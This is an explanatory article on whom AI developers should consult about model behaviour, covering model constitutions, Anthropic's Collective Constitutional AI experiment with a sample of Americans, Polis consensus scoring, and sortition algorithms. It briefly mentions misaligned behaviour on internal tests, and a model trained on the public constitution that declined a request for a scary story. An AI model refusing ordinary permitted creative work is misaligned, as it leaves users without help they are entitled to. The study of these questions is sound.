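# Whom to ask about AI decisions: representative American samples, affected stakeholders or a global public

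## Who decides how AI systems behave, and who could be asked?

Public participation in AI governance is the practice of asking people outside an AI company or a government department how AI systems should behave and what rules should apply to them. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The companies that build them decide most questions about their behaviour themselves, but since 2023 some have also asked members of the public. Anyone who does this has to choose whom to ask. They could ask a demographic cross-section of one country, in the best-known case the adult population of the United States. They could ask the people and organisations that a decision affects most, whether or not they use the system. Or they could ask a worldwide public, which could mean a product's users everywhere or people in many countries.

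### Who writes the rules now

AI developers set out the values and rules they train a model to follow in a document called a *model constitution*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), its announcement of the current document for the Claude models, that Claude uses the constitution to produce training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses, which Anthropic can use to train later models. Changing the wording can therefore change the answers that a very large number of people receive.

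*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes who contributed what, and its named human authors all work for Anthropic. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith wrote much of the material on honesty, safety and concentrations of power, and led the revision of the autumn 2025 draft. Chris Olah drafted a large part of the discussion of the model's nature and helped gather outside comments. Jared Kaplan helped set the document's direction, and Holden Karnofsky gave feedback and coordinated its release. The byline also includes "several Claude models", which gave feedback on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text. More than thirty other employees commented.

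Sixteen people from outside the company gave detailed feedback, including the philosopher Will MacAskill and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison identified two Catholic clergymen among them: Brendan McGuire, a Californian pastor with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) adds that the reviewers included two Harvard law teachers, Jonathan Zittrain and Jordi Weinstock, a California judge and a Vatican official.

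These people are not a statistically representative sample of the public. Anthropic mentions no survey, panel or assembly in the acknowledgements or the announcement. It refers there to "various external experts" and earlier versions of Claude, and expects to consult more experts on future versions of the document. Public data may still have reached the drafters. Three of the employees who commented (Esin Durmus, Deep Ganguli and Alex Tamkin) had earlier worked with Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) on *Collective Constitutional AI*, the paper about Anthropic's experiment in asking Americans to choose rules for a chatbot. But the acknowledgements thank contributors at length, and it would be odd to leave out a public sample. Zittrain, speaking on a Harvard panel in September 2026, said Anthropic had been open that its document is not a constitution "flowing from the governed".

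Anthropic has since consulted more widely, again by invitation. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes its dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which Anthropic hopes may inform the constitution. It sought them out for their traditions' knowledge of how to form good character. The one concrete result it reports followed a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task, and saw markedly less misaligned behaviour on several internal tests. This is a useful contribution of ideas, but people can contribute ideas without representing anyone else.

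OpenAI has more channels for the general public, though its employees write and approve the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on it or propose a change, dozens of staff have written parts of it, and a group from several departments approves the final updates. The company reports that public feedback has led to many changes. It collects this feedback through forms, published criticism and efforts to gather what it calls democratic inputs. OpenAI does not specify how much weight this feedback carries against an internal objection.

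### The decisions at issue

"How AI should behave" covers decisions of several kinds, and different people control each.

The broadest is a model's default behaviour, meaning what it does when nobody has instructed it otherwise. OpenAI separates defaults from hard rules, which no user or developer can override. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. The defaults leave more room for dispute. For example, OpenAI says that if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should supply it without first raising the ethics of selling tobacco, but many thoughtful people would want the model to raise the ethics first.

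Other rules apply only to one deployment, meaning a model as a particular organisation uses it. Companies that build products on a model can change many of its defaults for their own customers. Developers also make separate models for special purposes, and Anthropic wrote its constitution only for its mainline, general-access models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, highlights Anthropic's statement to TIME magazine that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

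A company's safety policy describes which dangers the company tests for and what safeguards it puts in place as its models grow more capable. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) contains goals that the company sets for itself and may revise. Anthropic publishes a redacted version and gives the full text to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in choosing the board. Members of the public asked about the roadmap would have to judge it without seeing the full text.

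Public regulation is the remaining kind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points to transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and now wants binding federal rules modeled on those for aviation, with mandatory technical testing of the most advanced systems. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) traces the federal government's interest in the values that models express through executive orders and procurement rules. Regulation already has a partial answer to the question of whom to ask, because legislators answer to a defined electorate. Whoever sets a chatbot's defaults answers to no comparable body. That could change in time. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, imagines that documents like the one he helped to write might become subject to "more official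 democratic processes".

### Whose views count, and how to choose the people who give them

Proposals for public input often treat two questions as one. The first is which population has a claim to be heard. The *target population* of a survey or an assembly is everyone whose views the organisers claim to represent, such as US adults or all users of a product. The second question is how to select the few hundred or few thousand people who will answer from a population that may number hundreds of millions. An argument about one question doesn't settle the other. Even a perfect random sample of Americans doesn't show that a company was right to ask Americans. Similarly, a company with a strong case for consulting nurses must still decide whether to choose them by lot or call their union.

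*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the people an AI system will affect from the people developers consult. It draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The paper starts from a "stakeholder population" of people whom the system will affect and whose preferences developers would ideally take into account. Some of them, such as small children, would need others to speak for them. Developers can seldom ask everyone in this population, so they need a smaller group that represents it. To choose that group, the paper suggests drawing on existing work on selecting citizens' assemblies and on *stratified sampling*, in which a researcher divides a population into groups and draws from each. Stakeholders could also choose the group without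 sampling, by electing representatives or by delegating their say to someone they trust, who could delegate it again.

On this account, "stakeholders" can be the population to be consulted, while "representative" describes the group that organisers select from it. For example, a sample of gig workers whose pay is set by an algorithm could be highly representative of such workers. Someone who wants to ask a cross-section of Americans and someone who wants to ask affected people disagree about the target population, and either might select participants by lottery.

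Conitzer and colleagues also suggest an unusual test of whether a subset of people is good enough, which is that the model resulting from their feedback should be sufficiently close to the one that would have resulted from everyone's. Matching the subset to the population on age or income helps only to the extent that those traits correlate with the opinions in question. If views on how a chatbot should discuss abortion follow religion more closely than income, a sample with the right spread of incomes could still produce the wrong model. The test is hard to apply because nobody has the whole population's feedback for comparison, but it gives organisers a reason to choose balancing traits that are relevant to the question being asked.

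Much of a chatbot's manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind those people prefer. Conitzer and colleagues note that researchers have found these people through Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and similar paid-task marketplaces. These contract workers have influenced how models behave, though no one had argued that they were the right population to ask or a fair sample of it.

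An *affected person* is someone whose interests a decision changes, whether or not they use the system, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer runs through an AI screening tool. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues make a related distinction between "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and third parties, whose interests it should give weight to. The applicant would normally be a third party. A *stakeholder* is any person or organisation with a particular interest in a decision, including affected people, workers, advocacy groups and the companies that deploy a model. The employer who bought the screening tool is therefore a stakeholder. Writers use the word loosely. For example, OpenAI writes that "cross-functional stakeholders" approve changes to the Model Spec, meaning its own departments.

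A *global sample* is meant to cover people in many countries, as OpenAI's 2025 survey on model behaviour was. Such a sample can be weighted in different ways. A sample of 1,000 people would include about 40 Americans if it followed world population, and about five if every country counted equally. If it followed a product's users, the number would depend on the company's records.

Other terms describe how organisers choose participants. A *representative sample* is a group whose make-up matches the target population on stated traits. For example, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that the company sought about 1,000 US adults who were roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. Organisers fill a *quota sample* from volunteers, without random selection, until each demographic category reaches its target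 number. Suppose a survey firm wants 500 women and 500 men. Once it has 500 women, it turns away any others but keeps admitting men. The finished sample can match the census in every category the firm tracks and still be unrepresentative in other ways, for example if everyone in it enjoys filling in online surveys.

*Sortition* means choosing the members of a decision-making or advisory body by lottery, usually with demographic quotas. Juries are a familiar example of selection by lot, though courts do not usually apply such quotas. A *mini-public* is a small group, chosen to mirror a population, that learns about a question, discusses it and gives a judgement. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes one for the documents described above. A representative group of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing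 on AI. They would choose three model constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three.

Even when a group is well chosen, someone has to combine its answers into a decision, and the result can depend on the method. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C, and the same rankings produce a different winner under each of three methods. Under the Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs, which compares the options two at a time, puts B first.

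### Legitimacy, and what people are asked to do

People who call for public input usually want it to make a decision legitimate, which can mean two things. *Normative legitimacy* depends on whether people have good reason to accept a decision-maker's right to decide, while *perceived legitimacy* depends on whether they do accept a decision as fairly made. Either can exist without the other. A company could run a scrupulous lottery that the public never hears about or does not trust. It could also win wide approval for a rule by polling a contented majority and leaving out the minority it harms.

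Conitzer and colleagues predict that wider input will produce a fairer system, which bears on normative legitimacy, and "broader buy-in", which is close to perceived legitimacy. They also expect more accurate answers on questions of fact, a separate benefit that a panel of experts might also provide. A survey can measure whether people accept a decision, but whether they ought to accept it has to be argued, even when approval is high.

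Any of the populations above can be polled or asked to deliberate, but the results mean different things. A poll records what people think when they are asked. In deliberation, organisers give participants information and time to argue with one another before they judge. A good poll of Americans shows what they currently think about, say, whether a chatbot should volunteer moral advice, though many of them may never have considered it. After three months of briefing, the members of Frazier's council would know far more about AI than their neighbours and might well disagree with them. Their verdict would be better evidence than a poll of what the public would conclude with the same preparation, but a company that cited it as public opinion would be misdescribing it.

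## What happened when Anthropic asked a sample of Americans?

In 2023, Anthropic trained an experimental chatbot on rules that about a thousand Americans had voted for. It ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, and they called the method Collective Constitutional AI. Claude's constitution at the time was a list of 58 short principles that Anthropic's employees had put together, borrowing from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers wanted to know what list the public would produce and whether a model trained on it would behave differently.

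### Why these Americans

Huang and colleagues begin their paper by saying that developers anticipate harms best by working with affected communities, and that the people a technology harms most are well placed to recognise those harms. This reads like an argument for asking those people, but the researchers recruited a cross-section of US adults.

Their reasons were mostly practical. In an earlier account on Anthropic's website, Huang and colleagues say they also discussed advertising on social media, placing opinion pieces in the press, asking their own contacts, and starting from affinity groups such as Black in AI and letting members bring in others. They judged a representative US sample to be a reasonable and manageable first step. They add in the paper that several of the team lived in the United States and knew it well. These are sensible reasons for a pilot, but they concern convenience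 rather than Americans' claim to be heard. Most of the alternatives were ways of recruiting people, and only starting from affinity groups would clearly have changed which population the team was asking.

The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 adults. The team tried to balance the sample on age, gender, income and geography, but not race, because PureSpectrum's demographic tools did not cover it.

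The team also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants had to report having discussed "Generative AI/Chat GPT" with friends or family in the past month and having read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had produced spam and rambling submissions unrelated to AI. Huang and colleagues thought the filter would not bias the sample much, because a March 2023 survey had found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But many people who have heard of a product have not recently read about it and discussed it. Besides having the usual limits of online panels, the sample therefore represented only US adults who were already following the subject, and affected people who had never discussed a chatbot could not vote.

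### How people voted

The participants used Polis, an open-source website where people write short statements and vote on each other's. Taiwan's government has used it to consult citizens about regulating Uber. Anthropic had already worked with the Polis team on combining the site with language models, the subject of *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023).

Participants were told in the instructions that their votes would help choose rules for an AI chatbot and that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Each person saw one statement at a time and could agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add statements. Participants did not discuss anything with one another, so the process, which Anthropic called online deliberation, was closer to a poll in which the respondents also write the questions. Huang and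 colleagues list real discussion between participants among their suggested improvements.

The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. The published average of 34 votes per person seems to be a mistake, since 34 is the average number of votes per statement.

The researchers wrote 21 seed statements to start the process, because people in the pilots had not known what kind of rule to propose. They adapted seven of these from Anthropic's own constitution and made some of the others deliberately contentious, such as one that would have the AI prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made a material difference, since participants soon had so many other statements to vote on. But at least nine of the 21 seeds reached the final public constitution, alone or merged with similar statements, which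 suggests they had more influence. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic offers the public's principle on human rights as an example of agreement with its own document, but the researchers had adapted that statement from the document. Participants did approve of it, but their votes aren't evidence that the public arrived at the idea independently.

The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements on its own, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything that a constitution could not put into effect. This left only 275 statements, about a quarter of those contributed. The removed statements included proposals that people with criminal records be kept from using AI and that the AI report illegal activity. A list of principles for choosing between two answers can't do either, so the moderators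 had a good reason to remove them. Still, some participants evidently wanted a say in who may use AI and what it should do about crime, and the process left those views out.

### How Polis measures agreement

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups using their votes, not their demographics. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains the method. The software arranges the votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and records 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. If someone never saw a statement, it fills in the average vote on that statement. It then reduces the grid to a two-dimensional map that places people with similar votes close together, and a clustering algorithm divides them into two to five groups.

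In Anthropic's experiment the algorithm found two groups. It had many missing votes to fill in, since even if every vote had gone to one of the 275 surviving statements, the average participant would have voted on only about 14% of them. The paper gives the group sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 people in the sample. The sizes probably include invalid participants whom the team later removed, because the same picture appears in the 2023 account and, according to its caption there, uses raw data from before their removal.

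The researchers ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*. To calculate it, Polis estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees with a statement, and multiplies these probabilities together:

score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2) × …

The score runs from 0 to 1, and low agreement in one group is enough to pull it down. Suppose one group contains 65% of participants and the other 35%. If 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, its pooled support is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.76, but its group-aware score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If 76% of each group agreed, pooled support would be the same, but the score would be 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58. The formula therefore favours statements that both groups like over statements that divide them, which Small and colleagues say helps prevent a tyranny of the majority.

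But this protection depends on the minority being an opinion group of its own. Imagine 1,000 participants, split into groups of 650 and 350, and a statement that 50 members of the larger group all reject. If 95% of everyone else agrees with it, support is about 88% in the larger group and 95% in the smaller, and the score is 0.83, which would have been high enough to enter the public constitution. If Polis had put those 50 people in a third group, the score would have fallen almost to zero. Whether Polis separates them depends on how much their votes differ from other people's over the whole list. For example, a few blind participants might vote like everyone else on honesty and bullying, and differ only on how a chatbot should describe images. Polis would place them among the majority, and their objection would barely lower the score. The public constitution does include a principle about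 accessibility for people with disabilities, but it was included because most voters in both groups liked it.

Other ways of choosing statements are designed to represent small groups. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) uses a standard called justified representation. If organisers choose *k* statements for *n* people, then in any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all agree with some statement, at least one person must agree with something on the final list. For 75 statements and 1,002 people, a group of 14 would be large enough. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) tested rules of this kind on the views of American samples about the right to protest. When only a few statements could be chosen, these rules usually left fewer people with nothing they agreed with than a consensus rule,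 which ranked statements by their lowest approval in any political group. The consensus rule is similar to Polis's score but not identical. It is doubtful that justified representation would have changed a list of 75 principles much, because a group of 14 would count as represented if one member agreed that a chatbot should be truthful. To protect a minority from a particular principle that harms it, organisers would need something stronger, such as a separate count of the minority's votes.

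### From statements to a constitution

The researchers still had to choose a cut-off score. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the top-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well. The last statement scored 0.723, which became the effective cut-off. To reach it, a statement needed the agreement of about 85% of each group if the groups agreed equally, and never less than 72% of either. More than half of the 275 statements fell short. The team chose this cut-off for practical rather than democratic reasons. They wanted a list comparable to Anthropic's, and they were unsure whether the training method would work with a very different one.

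Huang and colleagues then merged overlapping statements, though they were not sure this was the right choice. Keeping the repeated statements would have given some ideas extra weight merely because several people had typed them, but it would in some ways have better preserved majority opinion. Finally, they reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting public constitution had 75 principles.

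The public's constitution shared roughly half of its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and over half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often discouraged bad behaviour. The two seed statements that set individual liberty against the common good were left out because neither had enough support across the groups. Statements with low support overall were also left out, including one against training AI on diversity, equity and inclusion and another that AI should be an ordained minister.

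Participants largely agreed with one another. For the median statement, the share agreeing and the share disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues think this suggests that public participation might rise above party divisions. That may be too hopeful, because few people will vote against honesty or kindness, and the researchers themselves note that people who agree on a broad principle may disagree about how to apply it. The list also gives no guidance for when principles conflict. Polis records whether people agree with a rule but not how much they care about it. The team had built a prototype on a rival site, All Our Ideas, which asks people to choose between pairs of statements, but dropped it just before the launch. Small and colleagues consider that site ideal when participants broadly agree on the ideas but have different priorities, which is a fair description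 of these participants.

### The two models

Anthropic trained two small models, one on each constitution. In its method, Constitutional AI, a grader model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a given principle, and these choices guide the training. Everything else about the two models was the same, including the prompts and random seeds, so any differences between them should come from the constitutions. Huang and colleagues also compared both with Claude Instant 1.2, a model Anthropic had already released.

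| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness or harmfulness, Elo rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The public's rules did not make the model noticeably less capable. Paid US raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. They found the two models about equally helpful, as measured by Elo ratings, a type of score borrowed from chess.

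The last row is harder to interpret because the paper's text calls this score "harmlessness", which would put Anthropic's version ahead, while its table labels the same numbers "Harmfulness", which would put the public's version ahead. The paper describes the gap as only just statistically significant, and the 2023 account reports no significant difference. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 22 points means that one model wins about 53% of comparisons, so the effect is small in either case. This evidence is too weak to show that the public's rules made the chatbot safer or more dangerous.

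The clearest gain was on BBQ, a test of social bias that gives a model too little information to answer a question and checks whether it falls back on a stereotype. The model with the public constitution was less biased than the one with Anthropic's constitution on all nine dimensions tested, with especially large improvements for disability and physical appearance. It was also less biased than Claude Instant 1.2 on six dimensions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the accessibility principle may explain the result for disability. The many principles about facts and impartiality could also have helped, since a model that sticks to the information it is given is less likely to guess from a stereotype. The researchers did not train models with individual principles removed, so they can't tell which ones mattered. In their 2023 account, they call the difference clear but small, and they found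 no other clear difference among the evaluations they chose.

One widely supported principle in the public constitution is that the model should prefer the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution began to write one. The participants who approved that principle probably did not want to ban horror stories. However, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public-constitution model gave a detailed and correct answer, while the other model declined to answer.

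### Representing Americans

The result hardest to reconcile with the claim that the model represents Americans comes from OpinionQA, a test that puts Pew Research Center survey questions to a model and measures how closely its answers match those of different groups of Americans. The model trained on the public constitution, whose rules Americans had chosen, matched every political group less closely than the other model did, scoring 2 to 3 percentage points lower with each, from very conservative to very liberal. Both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives.

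Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion, probably in response to the many principles about impartiality. Most people give an opinion in a survey, so declining lowers the model's score with everyone. If they are right, the result doesn't count against the public constitution, because people with political opinions might still want a chatbot that keeps out of politics.

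The experiment gives some evidence that the model represents Americans in the sense that its rules reflect what the participants wanted from a chatbot. It gives no evidence that the model holds typical American views, and the public's version did slightly worse on that measure. A company that wanted a chatbot to mirror public opinion would need to train it on people's opinions, and those same people might dislike the result.

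Even the claim about rules is only partly tested. Huang and colleagues define success as a model that behaves consistently with the public's preferences, and acknowledge that they had no direct measure of this. Contract workers rated the model's helpfulness, and the paper does not describe asking the 1,002 participants whether they accepted the merged list or liked the finished chatbot. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* called the experiment a success, which it was in the sense that it showed the process could be carried out from recruitment to a working model.

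### What the choice of sample explains

Because only the constitutions differed, the experiment is good evidence that changing a constitution changes a model. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of consulting a different public, because the two constitutions differed in how the organisers collected, filtered and worded the rules as well as in who proposed them.

Some features of the constitution seem to come from the participants. The accessibility principle is based on three separate statements about disability, which none of the seed statements mentioned. The researchers also merged ten statements about bias and objectivity, which suggests that this concern was common. Other features come from the procedure. The moderators kept out rules about access and enforcement, the comparison with Anthropic's 95 ideas set the cut-off, and the rewording turned prohibitions into preferences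 between two answers. With a lower cut-off or a different scoring rule, the same 1,002 people would have produced a different constitution.

The team also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. Readers therefore cannot tell from the paper whether, say, poorer participants wanted different rules from richer ones, or whether matching the sample on income had any effect. In a December 2023 policy memo, Huang and colleagues left open which people and communities to involve in later versions.

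The 75 public principles include nothing about respecting non-Western perspectives, and this omission may well come from asking only Americans. Anthropic's constitution contained four principles about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures, and the researchers gave participants a similar seed statement, that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives. Participants in Lagos or Jakarta might have kept it. But the researchers did not run the process with a second public, or even with another thousand Americans, so the experiment can't show whether the nationality of the sample made the difference.

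## What does a representative sample justify, and how representative is it in practice?

Anthropic chose Americans mostly for convenience, but there is also a principled argument for asking a cross-section of a population. Political theorists developed it largely with *citizens' assemblies* in mind, where members of the public chosen by lottery meet over several days to advise on a public question. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, cite Ireland's assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion, which led to successful referendums, and propose assemblies on AI. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, was then advising OpenAI's programme for democratic input.

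### The argument from political equality

The argument has four premises:

1. Everyone who has to live under a common rule has an equal claim to shape it.
2. They can't all take part in making it.
3. Giving each of them an equal chance of selection respects their equal claims.
4. Enthusiasts and organised lobbies find it harder to dominate a randomly chosen group than a process anyone can join.

If all four are true, whoever makes the rule has good reason to consult a random cross-section of the people who will live under it. DemocracyNext, a non-profit that favours citizens' assemblies, makes a similar argument about AI. It says that AI affects everybody but that people "can't all be involved in every decision all the time", so a lottery should choose who deliberates, and the responsibility can then rotate. DemocracyNext had no active project on AI when it published this argument, so it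 was stating a belief rather than reporting results.

The equal claim is easiest to defend for laws, because a country's laws bind all its residents. A chatbot's defaults matter a lot to some people and hardly at all to others, yet an equal chance of selection gives people in both groups the same say. The premise also doesn't single out any one country. Landemore and colleagues start from the billions of ordinary people whom AI will affect, and propose a global assembly alongside local ones.

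Cost is the obvious reason why people can't all take part, but Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) give another in *From Clicks to Consensus*. Websites already ask each visitor to consent to data collection, and very few visitors pay close attention to the notices. In other cases asking everyone is impractical, for example when a developer wants to train a model on data that people handed over years ago for a different purpose. Kyi and colleagues propose that a randomly selected panel decide on everyone's behalf whether to consent, and on what conditions. They have not tested such a panel. The proposal also relies heavily on equal chances of selection to justify the panel's decisions, because someone who objects to a decision would have had only a tiny chance of a seat.

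*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) quotes the theorist Fredrik Engelstad, who considered an equal chance of selection the strongest normative argument for sortition. But an equal chance is much less than an equal vote. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so if a company picks 1,000 of them at random to consult, each has about one chance in 260,000 of being chosen. Chances would also be equal, at zero, if the company consulted nobody. An equal chance is therefore a reason to choose participants by lottery, but the case for consulting anyone has to rest on people's claim to shape the rule.

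A company with hundreds of millions of users could put a question to all of them, but most would ignore it, and those who answered would not be typical. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, describe an online town hall that the White House ran early in Barack Obama's presidency. More than 92,000 people submitted questions, and visitors cast about 3.6 million votes for and against them. Seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana, although the country was coming out of an economic downturn. Observers attributed this to a campaign by NORML, a group that advocates legalisation. An open vote on how a chatbot should discuss abortion would attract similar campaigns. A lobby can't easily get its members chosen by lottery, though it can still try to persuade the people who are chosen.

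### Resembling the public

Supporters of sortition also value it because a large random group tends to resemble the population, which theorists call *descriptive representation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists this among the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's four views of representation. The others are formalistic representation, which concerns how representatives gain their position and answer for it; symbolic representation, in which someone stands for a group as a flag stands for a country; and substantive representation, in which someone acts in the group's interests. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* notes that German has separate verbs for two of these ideas, *vertreten* for acting on someone's behalf and *darstellen* for portraying something. A thousand Americans who match the census portray the public, but they have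 no duty to act for it and may vote purely in their own interest.

Pitkin thought descriptive representation left no room for leadership or initiative. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, disagrees. From her experience of town meetings, she concludes that a fairly random group of citizens has enough ability and public spirit to make a plausible, though not ideal, assembly. She still would not replace elected legislatures with random ones, because lawmaking for a large country takes skills that many politicians have spent their careers acquiring. Lacking those skills matters less when a random group only advises people who have them, as an assembly on a chatbot's rules probably would.

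Mansbridge thinks resemblance matters much more for deliberation than for adding up people's preferences. She argues that a deliberating body should ideally include someone who can speak for each group that might contribute new information or a perspective relevant to the decision, but that it need not reproduce every view in the population. If she is right, a poll about chatbots is misleading when its proportions are wrong, while an assembly with nearly perfect proportions can still go wrong because it didn't include the one person who knew how a screen reader handles a chatbot's answers.

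This concern with information is close to a separate argument for sortition, that varied groups make better judgements. Landemore and colleagues say that random selection captures a range of lived experience, so the resulting recommendations better match the wider population's preferences. DemocracySpot, the blog of public participation specialist Tiago Peixoto, gives examples: mixed groups are better at solving crimes, juries of ordinary citizens show less bias than professional judges, and Wikipedia articles improve when their editors differ in politics. Spada and Peixoto are more cautious in a later paper, warning that the benefit depends on how researchers define diversity and on the kind of problem.

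The argument from better judgement doesn't particularly favour a proportional cross-section. To find mistakes in a safety rule, organisers might do better with a group that heavily over-represents nurses, teenagers and former fraudsters. It is also unclear what "better" judgement means for some rules. People can check whether a group solved a crime, but there may be no correct answer to whether a chatbot should volunteer its views on selling tobacco.

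### Invitations, volunteers and lotteries

In practice, as Flanigan and colleagues describe, organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those who accept, typically only 2 to 5%, form a *pool* of volunteers. A computer program, the *selection algorithm*, then picks the panel from the pool by lottery, but only allows panels that satisfy the organisers' quotas, such as between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40. Theorists often picture organisers instead drawing names from the whole population and seating whoever comes up.

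The quotas are necessary because some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more readily than others, but they also make the lottery unequal. Suppose 40% of a city's adults are graduates, and 6% of invited graduates accept, compared with 2% of everyone else invited. The organisers send 10,000 invitations to fill a panel of 60.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 4,000 | 6,000 |
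| Volunteers | 240 | 120 |
| Seats under the quotas | 24 | 36 |
| Chance of a seat for each volunteer | 10% | 30% |
| Average chance of a seat for each person invited | 0.6% | 0.6% |

A non-graduate who volunteers is three times as likely to get a seat as a graduate who does. Among everyone invited, the two groups have equal average chances, but those averages combine people who would gladly serve with people who never would. Organisers can, however, give everyone an equal chance of an invitation, provided that everyone is on the list they draw from. Spada and Peixoto note that even official records such as electoral registers may leave out immigrants, homeless people and people who don't vote.

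When a panel must meet several quotas at once, the choice of algorithm greatly affects individual volunteers' chances of selection. Older programs add people one at a time, at random, but skip anyone who seems likely to make the quotas harder to meet later. Flanigan and colleagues examined one of these programs, which they call LEGACY, on data from ten real assemblies. In one, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%, but LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03%. The people it almost never chose tended to have many traits that were over-represented among the volunteers. For example, if older people, graduates and homeowners had all volunteered in large numbers, an older graduate who owned a home would have had very little chance of a seat.

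Flanigan and colleagues wrote a replacement called LEXIMIN. It builds a set of panels that all meet the quotas and assigns each one a probability of being drawn. It chooses these probabilities to make the lowest chance of any volunteer being selected as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. It then draws one panel at random. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a chance under LEGACY that was below the lowest chance under LEXIMIN. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the program's output into 1,000 numbered panels and used lottery machines to draw three digits in public. Each volunteer could see beforehand how many of the panels included them.

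Organisers in many countries now use algorithms of this type, though according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) some still use the older kind. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) explains that the newer algorithms spread the probability over only a few panels, so whether one volunteer gets a seat may almost determine whether another does. Many different lotteries also give people the same individual chances, and which one the organisers run depends only on the details of the software.

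De Azevedo and Gölz instead give every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. Drawing names at random until a panel meets the quotas would achieve this but take far too long. Their program, MAXENTROPY, gets the same result by counting the possible panels efficiently, and it worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems. They also removed one set of quotas at a time, such as those on age, to test how well each method represented traits that nobody was controlling. MAXENTROPY was more likely to satisfy the missing quotas by chance. This is useful because organisers can never list every trait that might matter. However, individual chances of selection are less equal than under LEXIMIN, though more equal than under LEGACY. A second version reduces this inequality by also taking a target chance for each volunteer as input.

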